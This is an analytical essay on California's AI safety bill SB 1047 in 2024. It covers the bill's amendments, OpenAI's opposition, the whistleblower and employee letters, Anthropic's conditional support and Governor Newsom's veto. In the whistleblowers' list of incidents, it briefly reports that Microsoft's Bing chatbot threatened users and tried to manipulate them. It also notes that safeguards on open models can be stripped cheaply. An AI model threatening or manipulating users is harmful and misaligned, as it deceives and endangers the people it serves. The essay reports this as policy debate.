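The change to the fine probably mattered most. Under the July draft, a company that skipped its safety tests could have been fined even if no harm followed. The final text would have let a court order that company to comply, but the company would have owed nothing. If one skipped test in a thousand led to harm, a $10 million fine would have an expected cost of only $10,000 per skipped test, even if the state caught every company that caused harm. Damages could be much larger than the fine, but they too would come only after harm had occurred.

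The removal of the perjury clause attracted more attention but probably mattered less. Y Combinator, which funds startups, had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Wiener replied that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury". He was right, since perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false. Brookings added that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges, so removing the clause may have made little practical difference.

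The July draft required developers' test plans to state which results would be good enough, much like the risk thresholds they had promised in Seoul. The final text let developers describe a testing procedure without saying what result would pass.

The amendments satisfied neither side. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported that some experts thought they undermined the bill. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI still opposed the bill and called the changes "more about optics than substance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). He said they might appease a couple of leading AI companies but did little for universities and open-source developers. Neither complaint fits all the amendments, since some made the bill stricter and others narrowed its effect on open models.

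### Did the bill only enforce existing promises?

This table compares the bill's main duties with the White House and Seoul pledges. "Only enforcement" means companies had already promised to do roughly what the bill required.

| Duty in the final bill | White House pledge | Seoul pledge | What the bill added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Yes | Yes | Only enforcement |
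| Publish and follow a safety protocol | No | Yes | Only enforcement |
| Protect models from theft | Unreleased models | Unreleased models | Partly new: also covered released models under the developer's control |
| Withhold a model that is too dangerous | No | Yes, by the company's own threshold | Partly new: the law defined the harm |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Share information on risks, no deadline | Work towards sharing information, no deadline | Partly new: deadline and duty to tell the state |
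| Be able to shut a model down | No | No | New |
| Yearly independent audit | Some outside testing, no audit | No | New |
| Signed statement to the Attorney General | No | No | New |
| Whistleblower protection | No | No | New |
| Customer checks by cluster operators | No | No | New |

Wiener also made a narrower claim, reported by LAist, that the bill's purpose was to codify the safety testing companies had already agreed to with President Biden and other leaders. That is accurate about testing, but the broader claim that the bill codified existing commitments is only partly true, since half the duties in the table were new.

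Most of the new duties let someone else check a company's work. A company could oppose the audits or the lawsuits without breaking its promises, but accepting those promises commits it to little if it rejects every way of checking them.

The bill required the companies to keep detailed test records, but it did not require them to publish a report on each significant new model, as they had promised the White House they would.

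### Who supported it and who opposed it

Wiener's best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern AI. Hinton, who used to work at Google, said it was critical to have "legislation with real teeth" and called California a natural place to start. Two days before the Assembly voted, Elon Musk posted on X that California should probably pass the bill, even though his own company, xAI, could have had to comply.

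Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, along with Y Combinator, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. Some opponents said they shared its aims. Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times' editorial board that Meta was "aligned" with Wiener's goals but worried about innovation, especially in open-source AI. He also called it "a really hard bill to red line and fix", so Meta apparently didn't expect amendments to win its support.

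Investors and the trade group argued that the bill would hurt startups. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that it applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", which Brookings called a misreading. The firm was partly right, because the July draft had no dollar threshold for fine-tuning, but the draft did have a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, more than most startups could spend on one model. The final text added the $10 million threshold in case prices fell.

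The objection from developers of open models was harder to answer. They publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and change the models. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Brookings thought the wording at the time was ambiguous, and the final text limited the requirement to models under the developer's control.

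However, open-model developers still had to take reasonable care. Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might well decide that releasing a dangerous one was unreasonable. Developers of closed models can fix or withdraw them after a problem appears, but Meta could not recall its Llama models. This put open developers at a disadvantage, and no amendment could have removed it without weakening the bill's protection against the most dangerous models. An open model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be at least as dangerous as a closed one, so it is hard to see why the law should have exempted it.

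Other critics said the bill dealt with far-off disasters when people needed protection from misinformation and invasions of privacy. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that other bills covered those subjects. On the day the committee amended SB 1047, eight California Democrats in the US House, including Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto it if it passed. Khanna said the bill would stifle innovation.

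### The votes and the veto

The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, according to Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test*. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to Tech Policy Press. Some early reports gave different totals. Ghaffary (2024), for example, reported 41 to 9 for the Assembly on the night of the vote. Overriding a veto by Newsom would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the 48 the bill received.

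Wiener's office also claimed public support. Its *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* cites polls that "repeatedly" showed overwhelming, bipartisan support, but gives no figures or question wording. That makes the claim weak evidence, because people's answers can easily change depending on whether a pollster describes the bill as requiring safety tests or as creating new liability for developers.

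Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He also accepted that the state might need to act alone, especially if Congress failed to act, so he didn't rely on the argument that only the federal government should regulate AI.

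His first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". The bill partly addressed this by having a state agency update the computing threshold every year from 2027. But the agency could not lower the $100 million cost threshold, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less than that to train from scratch.

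Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This objection makes sense for harms that depend on how people use a model, such as a bad medical decision. It is less convincing for biological weapons, since an attacker could get help from an ordinary chatbot. Newsom also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and pointed to work at the federal AI Safety Institute and in his own administration.

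Wiener replied in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Wiener had a point, since Newsom's first objection called for covering more models and his second for stricter rules only where the risk was high. The two objections are compatible only if Newsom wanted a law based on risk rather than size, and he did not explain how a regulator would identify the risky models without the kind of testing that SB 1047 required.

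Wiener also said that companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" and that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public". Calvin called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the power of the technology industry. The companies lobbied hard, but Newsom's message doesn't show how much that influenced him, and he also had a letter from eight members of his own party. Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while he could still change the bill, and said he would work with Newsom's AI safety group on legislation the following year.

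## OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and the employees who answered it, August to September 2024

OpenAI announced its opposition to SB 1047 on 21 August 2024, a week before the Assembly passed it. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, but of the three companies' chief executives, only OpenAI's had asked the Senate to create a licensing agency. Two former OpenAI employees replied the next day, and in September more than 100 current and former staff of leading AI companies publicly backed the bill.

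### Jason Kwon's letter to Wiener

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the letter telling Wiener why the company opposed SB 1047 (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI emailed the letter to at least one news site, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. By contrast, it had not expected the public to read its 2022 white paper on the EU's AI Act.

Kwon wrote that OpenAI supported the bill's focus on developing and deploying frontier systems safely, but he objected to a state doing the regulating. He argued that federal rules, "rather than a patchwork of state laws", would encourage innovation and help the United States lead on global standards. He added that the federal government is the main regulator of the telephone and the internet, and should be for AI too. No patchwork existed yet, since SB 1047 would have been the first law of its kind in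 the country. But the worry was plausible, and by 2026 both California and New York had frontier AI laws.

Kwon's most specific argument was about national security. The bill dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and gave enforcement to California's Attorney General and other duties to a new state board. He thought this work belonged to the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the defence and intelligence agencies, which have the specialists. If states competed for the same few people, he wrote, expertise would be spread more thinly and everyone would be less safe. He also said decisions about how open to make AI models were connected to export controls and investment rules, which are federal matters.

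Federal agencies have classified information about weapons that a state attorney general lacks, so they can better judge whether a model could help someone build one. But under SB 1047 developers would have tested their own models, so California wouldn't have had to make that judgment before a release. The lack of expertise would have mattered more in court, where someone would have had to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care against, say, a biological attack.

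Kwon also warned that the bill would drive companies, engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, but he did not estimate how many people would leave or name any company that planned to move. He cited Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley. Lofgren had told Wiener in a letter that she rarely commented to the California Legislature on state bills but felt obliged to this time (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Kwon quoted her warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California".

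Kwon didn't ask for any amendments either, although there was still time. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists amended versions of the bill on 19 and 22 August, before and after his letter. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, PYMNTS reported. He was nearly right. Kwon did mention the safety protocols, the Attorney General's powers and the new board, but he objected to all of them because they belonged to a state, which Wiener could not have fixed by changing the wording.

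Kwon did suggest that states write rules on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and help to build data centres and power plants. He said OpenAI was ready to work with state legislators on such bills. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, had already proposed a bill to outlaw discriminatory AI in areas such as housing, finance, insurance and health care. KQED named OpenAI, which had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, among the technology companies that lobbied against it. Bauer-Kahan withdrew the bill after a Senate committee narrowed it to employment. OpenAI may have objected only to the wider version, so its lobbying doesn't prove that Kwon's offer was insincere. But it does show that OpenAI was also fighting a state bill whose subject was much closer than SB 1047's to the ones he thought states should handle.

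### Why Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote back

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo dated their reply, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, 22 August. The letter was about OpenAI, and Altman in particular, but they addressed it to Governor Newsom, Senate leader Mike McGuire and Assembly leader Robert Rivas. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, wrote that they had sent it to Wiener. Wiener already supported the bill, whereas McGuire and Rivas led the chambers that were about to vote on it and Newsom could veto it.

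They had joined OpenAI, they wrote, to help make its systems safe, and had resigned because they lost trust that it would develop them "safely, honestly, and responsibly". They then listed incidents to explain why the public shouldn't rely on the company's word:

- OpenAI had made departing employees choose between their equity and their right to criticise it.
- It had deployed GPT-4 too early in India, in violation of its own internal safety procedures.
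- It had supplied the technology for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users and tried to manipulate them.
- It had claimed to have strict internal security despite a major breach, and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns.
- Prominent safety researchers had left, including co-founders of the company.

This evidence varies in quality. OpenAI had already admitted to the exit agreements and dropped them, but the India claim was more contested. In June, Kokotajlo had said some staff thought that Microsoft put an updated GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly, and Microsoft denied it at the time, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. On the departures, Kokotajlo told Goldman he estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of future, more powerful systems and that only about 16 were left. He suspected that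 many of them shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it, but he said he couldn't speak for all of them.

SB 1047's rules on safety protocols, security and whistleblowers would have applied to some of this conduct, but the bill would not have addressed a badly behaved chatbot or researchers who quit.

Saunders and Kokotajlo conceded that none of the incidents had caused a catastrophe. They said this was only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system, not because the companies' safety processes could handle one. Their explanation is hard to test in advance, since a company with excellent plans for dangerous models and a company with none could both have had the same record in 2024. But the India episode, if they described it correctly, is worrying because a company that skips its own procedure for a fairly safe model may well skip it for a dangerous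 one, especially if a competitor is about to release something better.

### Their four answers to OpenAI

Kwon had pointed to federal work already under way: the White House's voluntary commitments, President Biden's executive order on AI, and three bills that OpenAI had endorsed. One bill would give the new US AI Safety Institute the formal backing of Congress, another would give more researchers access to resources for AI research, and the third would fund AI education. Saunders and Kokotajlo called the federal efforts "woefully inadequate" because they didn't protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe.

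They were right about the three bills. Kwon cited the bills as examples of legislation "to regulate frontier AI models", but by his own descriptions none would have required a developer to do anything. Biden's order was stronger because it required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. But it didn't let officials block a release, and a president can revoke an order without Congress, as Donald Trump did in January 2025. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" the order, but companies don't sign executive orders. OpenAI had signed the voluntary commitments of July 2023.

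Saunders and Kokotajlo next answered that California couldn't wait for Congress, whose members had "explicitly said that they aren't willing to pass meaningful AI regulation". This overstated their source, an article about one man, Steve Scalise, although as House majority leader he had a large say in which bills came to a vote. But their forecast was correct. Fortune (2024) had reported in July that Congress had mostly given up on AI legislation until after that year's elections, and more than two years later it still had not passed a frontier AI law. It had also not passed a general data privacy law, despite many years of debate.

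They also argued that OpenAI and its rivals had already "largely agreed" to the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul, and that the main difference was that SB 1047 would make the companies show the public that they were keeping their word. The companies had agreed to testing and safety protocols, but half the bill's main duties were new, so OpenAI could have opposed the bill without breaking a promise. Kwon didn't object to any of those new duties, which weakened OpenAI's case.

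Finally, Saunders and Kokotajlo responded to OpenAI's warning that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. They called these fears "contrived" and pointed out that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in the state, wherever they were based. They added that OpenAI had "said the same thing about the EU AI Act, but it didn't happen".

The point about doing business in California is strong, because it removes the main reason to move. Companies could still keep their models out of California altogether, as Lofgren suggested, but they would have to give up one of the world's richest markets. The European comparison is weaker. The EU softened its draft after Altman threatened to leave, so OpenAI never had to choose between leaving and obeying the version that prompted the threat. The Act had also come into force only three weeks before Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote,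 and its duties for general-purpose models would not apply for another year. OpenAI stayed in Europe after those duties took effect, which is better evidence for their view than any they had in August 2024.

### Was Altman's call for regulation hollow?

Most of the press coverage was about Altman. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that he had "repeatedly called for AI regulation" and now opposed it. They quoted his Senate testimony and a statement that OpenAI would "obviously" comply with and "aggressively support all regulation". The statement comes from a private email that Altman sent Elon Musk in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and they took it from Musk's lawsuit against the company. The email is a poor guide to what Altman thought nine years later, and "all regulation" is hard to take literally.

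Reporters made the accusation harsher. Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill* referred to Altman's "hypocrisy", and Windows Central ran a headline calling his public support for regulation a facade. Saunders and Kokotajlo used neither word. They accused OpenAI of scare tactics and of not arguing in good faith, but concluded about its promises only that its opposition raised "questions about the strength of those commitments".

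In Business Insider's *Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'* (2024), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047" and referred the reporter to Kwon's letter. The spokesperson didn't say which statement was wrong. OpenAI could fairly complain that Saunders and Kokotajlo had left out its support for the bill's aims, but they had addressed its main argument, since two of their four answers were about federal law.

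That argument for opposing a state bill is also consistent with what Altman told the Senate. He had asked for a federal agency, and never said he wanted fifty states to write their own rules.

Altman's testimony is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's lack of interest in what the bill required. SB 1047 required the independent audits he had asked for but no licence, and it let developers design their own tests. By the standard of his testimony, OpenAI should have found a federal version of the bill too weak.

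OpenAI might have had one good reason to prefer Altman's stricter scheme. A company with a licence knows in advance that it is allowed to release its model. Under SB 1047, it might have learned from a court, only after something had gone wrong, that it had not taken reasonable care. Kwon may have had something like this in mind when he said that federal policies could provide "clarity and certainty", but he didn't make the argument.

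OpenAI could have shown most convincingly that it really wanted a federal law instead by backing a federal bill, or publishing one of its own, with duties at least as strict as those in SB 1047. None of the three bills Kwon named was nearly that strict. OpenAI could also have offered to support Wiener's bill if he added a clause ending the state law once Congress passed a comparable one, but Kwon never suggested this. Such a clause would have dealt with the patchwork of state laws, and Wiener would have given up little by adding it, because Congress could preempt California's law anyway, as Saunders and Kokotajlo pointed out.

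A sincere reason to oppose even a temporary state law is that Congress may feel less need to act once companies have built their compliance around California's rules, which would leave one state's legislature setting policy for the whole country. But a state law could just as easily make Congress more likely to act, since companies that dislike state rules have a strong reason to lobby for federal ones. Before California legislated, no state had rules, so companies that wanted national uniformity already had it.

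In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53, so it no longer held the position that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. It may have been sincere in 2024 and changed its mind after two more years without a federal law. Or it may never have minded state regulation as much as Kwon said, and simply disliked SB 1047.

Kokotajlo made a different version of the charge to Goldman, which is in some ways stronger because it doesn't depend on how anyone reads Altman's testimony. He said that OpenAI's opposition was "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". Under that plan, as he described it, OpenAI and others in the industry would study the long-term risks, get companies to make voluntary commitments about what to do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and then use the results as a template for legislation. If the commitments were always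 supposed to become law, a company that praises them but opposes the law has abandoned the second half of the plan. But the evidence for the plan is Kokotajlo's own account, and the legislation it called for needn't have been state law.

Neither version shows that OpenAI would break its promises. A company that intends to test its models may still oppose a bill because it fears lawsuits or mistakes by regulators. Suppose 100 companies mean to keep their safety promises and 100 plan to cut corners. If 60 of the honest companies and 90 of the corner-cutters oppose an enforceable bill, then 90 of the 150 opponents are corner-cutters, so learning that a company opposes the bill raises the chance that it plans to cut corners from 50 to 60 percent. Opposition is therefore a reason to trust a company a bit less, but it is much weaker evidence than finding out whether the company ran the tests.

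### The employees' statement of September 2024

Legislators had been hearing from AI company employees since the start of the summer. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published in June for the bill's hearing, opened with a quotation from the two-week-old "Right to Warn" letter.

On 9 September, while Newsom was considering the bill, a much larger group of current and former employees published a statement urging him to sign it. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatories, while Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120. More people may have signed later, since the bill's supporters were citing more than 120 signatories by the end of the month.

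Only 37 of the 113 signatories, about a third, worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta, according to San Francisco Standard figures reported by Tech.co. Some people signed anonymously, so a few more may have been contradicting their employers. The rest included former employees and staff of companies that had not opposed the bill. Chris Olah was a co-founder of Anthropic, which thought the bill was probably beneficial, and Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI, whose owner, Musk, had already said that California should probably pass it. Hinton, Saunders, Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, the former co-head of OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, also signed.

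The signatories wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such harms and to put reasonable safeguards in place, and they called the bill "a meaningful step forward". The week before, a group of academics that included Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School had admitted that the bill didn't address every risk but called it a "solid step forward".

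Thousands of people worked for these companies and only 37 signed, so the statement doesn't show that most employees disagreed with their managers. People who sign such a statement also probably worry about AI more than their colleagues do. But signing took some courage, because OpenAI had dropped its exit agreements only that May, and even SB 1047 would not have protected employees who made a public statement.

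Some of the signatories built or tested these models for a living, so their claim that companies could do the testing was good evidence against opponents who said the bill demanded the impossible. But Kwon had argued that Congress should be the one to require the tests, not that OpenAI couldn't do them, and AI researchers have no more authority than anyone else on who should require them.

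## Anthropic's conditional support for SB 1047 and the reactions to it, July to September 2024

On 21 August 2024, the day OpenAI came out against SB 1047, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic had declined to support the bill a month earlier, and legislators had since made many of the changes the company wanted. Supporters and opponents of the bill disagreed about how to interpret Anthropic's new position.

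### What Anthropic asked for in July

On 23 July, Anthropic sent a support-if-amended letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee. Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill "in its current form", but that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that regulation was needed. It wanted to keep the bill's "safety core", which would require frontier developers to write a safety and security protocol and be honest with the public about it, and would give them some incentive to make it work.

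Anthropic's main objection was that the July draft let the state seek large penalties from a company whose safety protocol fell short, even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic said its leaders had spent months writing its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. State officials had never built a frontier model, so Anthropic saw a substantial risk that they would be wrong about which precautions work.

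Anthropic instead proposed holding developers liable after harm occurred. Developers would decide what went into their safety protocols. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a company failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic gave the example of a terrorist who plans an attack on a laptop. Courts wouldn't hold the laptop's manufacturer liable, because it can't prevent this, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help. This was a concession, since Anthropic was accepting some responsibility for crimes others might commit with its products.

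This change would leave little to enforce in advance, so Anthropic saw no need for the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state agency whose mandate it called broad and vague. It worried that the agency might harm startups or independent developers, depending on its political agenda. Anthropic also wanted to delete the bill's rules on uniform pricing, which had nothing to do with catastrophes, and its identity checks on large cloud customers, which the company said duplicated federal requirements.

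The whistleblower request is harder to defend. Anthropic wanted to protect only employees who reported false statements or breaches of their company's own protocol, because it feared that broader wording would let people leak trade secrets over tenuous concerns. Under Anthropic's version, the new protections would not have covered an employee who warned the Attorney General about a dangerous model if the company had followed its protocol and made no false statements.

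Anthropic promised to support the bill if the Legislature made all the changes the company had requested, but said it "may or may not" do so if the Legislature made only some of them.

### Whether liability after harm would have worked

Some people who worried about catastrophic risk thought Anthropic's central request would severely weaken the bill. In *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, the user RobertM wrote that the change would remove the bill's main means of preventing catastrophes. RobertM acknowledged that the state might also use that power to impose unjustified costs, and was unsure whether the July draft was good overall.

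A commenter on the post explained why liability can fail for very large harms. A developer with access to $5 billion could pay for all the damage if its model contributed to $1 billion in harm, but only a little over 1 percent if the damage were $400 billion.

This limit affects which precautions are financially worthwhile for the developer. A safety measure might cost $50 million and lower the chance of the $400 billion disaster by one in a thousand. It would prevent $400 million in expected damage, so society should want it. But it would save the developer only $5 million in expected liability, because the developer can never lose more than $5 billion. A company that looked only at its legal costs would skip it. The commenter proposed penalising unsafe practices before they cause harm, as regulators do with nuclear power plants.

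Another commenter suggested compulsory insurance, which would help only if insurers priced the risk accurately and stayed solvent after the first disasters. In his August letter, Amodei mentioned insurance regulation as one possible source of incentives, but Anthropic had not asked for it in July.

Anthropic also argued that its approach should appeal to honest sceptics of catastrophic risk, who could choose not to guard against it "at their own peril", although most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

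Amodei told Newsom that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three. This timing was also a problem because, if both of his earliest dates were right, serious misuse would become possible a year before the rules came.

Anthropic's worry about bad rules was reasonable, given how unsettled safety testing was in 2024. Its proposal let the state act against a company that ignored its own safety protocol, but not against one that followed a bad protocol, unless a catastrophe was imminent.

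### What Anthropic got

The table below compares each of Anthropic's requests with the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Anthropic presented the first six as its main changes and the other nine as minor.

| Anthropic's request | Outcome | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly granted | Main fine only after harm or an imminent threat, but court orders over any violation |
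| Consider the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care | Granted | One of several factors for a court |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly granted | No division, but an existing agency took over some of its powers |
| Delete uniform pricing | Granted | No pricing rules |
| Delete identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused | Checks remained |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Refused | Protection also for warnings about an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
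| Require less exact and repeatable test plans | Partly granted | No need to state passing results in advance, but detailed test records |
| Make clear that outsiders can test a model early | Granted | Exception for "reasonable evaluation" |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Granted | Signed statement with no criminal penalty |
| Exclude authorised military operations from "critical harm" and delete its catch-all clause | Refused | Catch-all clause remained, with no military exclusion in the definition |
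| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the state | Partly granted | Publication, plus a copy for the Attorney General and the full version on request |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Refused | Contractors remained |
| Cover fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly granted | $10 million threshold only |
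| Replace deletion of a model's weights with secure storage | Partly granted | No mention of deletion, but courts could order other relief |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Refused | 72 hours |

In total, legislators granted four requests, partly granted six and refused five, which fits Amodei's description of the amended bill as "halfway between" Anthropic's version and the original. Mowshowitz (2024) disputed this description in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*. He counted five of Anthropic's six main requests as fully or mostly granted, all but the one about cloud customers, and put its success at 75 percent or more when the requests were weighted by importance. He must therefore have counted the whistleblower request as at least mostly granted, but Amodei listed it among the issues that legislators had not addressed.

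Mowshowitz was right that a simple count understates how much Anthropic won. The change to the fines mattered far more than the reporting deadline, for example, and on fines the final bill may even have been more lenient than Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic had been willing to let the state act against a company that lied about its protocol, even before any harm occurred. It didn't specify the penalty, but the final bill allowed a court order in that case and not the main fine.

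Amodei still had concerns, which he described in his letter to Newsom (Anthropic, 2024). He wrote that a state agency could set binding requirements for auditors checking developers' compliance with the whole bill, including its standard of reasonable care. He feared that officials might use the audits to bring back the detailed rules Anthropic had opposed. He also thought the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred left room for overreach. The checks on cloud customers, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower rules also concerned him, but he expected the burdens to be manageable if officials used good judgment.

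### Was the August letter an endorsement?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, shared the company's August letter to Newsom in a post that Mowshowitz reproduced. "This isn't an endorsement," he wrote, but "a view of the costs and benefits of the bill". Anthropic had put "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" in the subject line of its July letter, but the August subject line gave only the bill's number and author. Organisations that write to the governor normally state there whether they support or oppose a bill. Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill, and wrote that Anthropic was "not certain" its benefits outweighed its costs.

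Other people described the letter more generously. In *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Anthropic "dithered" over an earlier version but ultimately supported the bill. Shirin Ghaffary of Bloomberg said that Anthropic had voiced support without fully endorsing the bill. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* (2024), which supporters wrote after the veto, said that Anthropic believed the bill was "good on balance".

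Anthropic broke no promise by stopping short of an endorsement of SB 1047, because it had committed to supporting the bill only if it got every change it asked for. By contrast, it explicitly endorsed SB 53 in 2025, writing "Anthropic is endorsing SB 53".

Mowshowitz thought the details of the August letter were much more favourable than its introduction and would have been consistent with a full endorsement. Amodei wrote that companies like his could feasibly comply with the bill, and that its thresholds would largely exempt smaller developers. He saw "very little downside" in requiring companies to adopt protocols and tell the truth about them. He pointed out that nothing at the time stopped a company from making misleading statements about its protocol or test results.

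Amodei also answered the argument OpenAI made the same day. He agreed that national security risks might in theory be best handled at the federal level, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. He suggested that California could rely on guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, which would address some of OpenAI's concern about expertise.

The letter was useful to Wiener because a company that the bill would regulate had assessed it favourably and said it could comply. The journalist Garrison Lovely thought this undermined opponents' claims that the bill would be a disaster.

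### Praise, and complaints from both sides

Saunders and Kokotajlo preferred Anthropic's conduct to OpenAI's, even though they disagreed with some of the amendments. Anthropic had named the provisions it disliked, proposed replacements, and changed its position once it got many of them.

Mowshowitz thanked Amodei for the letter but couldn't understand why a company that expected such dangerous systems so soon was afraid of enforcement before harm occurred. He wrote that Anthropic wanted to rely on deterrence until something went horribly wrong, however irresponsibly a developer behaved. He added that he wished Anthropic were a company from which this letter would have been a disappointment.

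RobertM had similarly complained that the July letter didn't seem to propose what one would expect from a company mainly concerned with averting existential risk. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, described the August amendments as "loosening legal liability" but thought the bill's framework was intact. Wiener had made real concessions to win Anthropic's support and got only part of it. People who already thought the company had weakened the bill had good reason to be annoyed when it declined to say it supported the amended version.

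Wiener denied that he had given away too much. "I would not agree to amendments that would make it weak," he told KQED in *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*. In a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, he called the amendments he had accepted "very reasonable".

Opponents of the bill attacked Anthropic for the opposite reason. According to Mowshowitz, one of them accused the company of being behind the bill and called for a boycott, in a post that more than 600,000 people viewed. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, warned that Anthropic's paying customers would notice "how decelerationist" it was, meaning how eager to slow AI down. Brian Chau, himself a critic of the bill, was uncomfortable with this and warned his own side about purity spirals.

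Many opponents suspected regulatory capture. Alexander replied that OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill, which would be odd if it had been a plot to help big AI companies. This is a good answer to the claim that the bill favoured large developers in general, but a weaker one to the claim that the bill favoured Anthropic, because it required something like the policy Anthropic already had and had found a reasonable burden. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies, so Anthropic's advantage over its main rivals would have been small.

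Anthropic's requests don't fit the capture theory very well either. It asked for a fine-tuning threshold that would exempt more of its smaller competitors, whereas a company that wanted to burden them would have tried to bring more of them under the law. For a model that cost $500 million to train, Anthropic's version would have covered only fine-tuning that cost more than $50 million. Anthropic also wanted the state to be able to raise the bill's other thresholds. Its requests for weaker enforcement, a longer reporting deadline and fewer protected whistleblowers served its interests more obviously, since they would have reduced the law's burden on Anthropic itself. This self-interest supports the complaint from the safety side, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere, because a company that honestly feared clumsy enforcement would have asked for much the same things.

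### Did the amendments help the bill?

Wiener told KQED that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom, given California's large budget deficit. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass.

The amendments won over fewer people than Anthropic had predicted. In July it blamed much of the opposition on provisions outside the bill's "safety core" and hoped that removing them would attract a wider range of supporters. Amodei repeated in August that the bill's backers had noticed the problem too late. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's view was naive. In his view, Andreessen Horowitz and others had run a well-funded disinformation campaign, and most opponents would have fought any bill.

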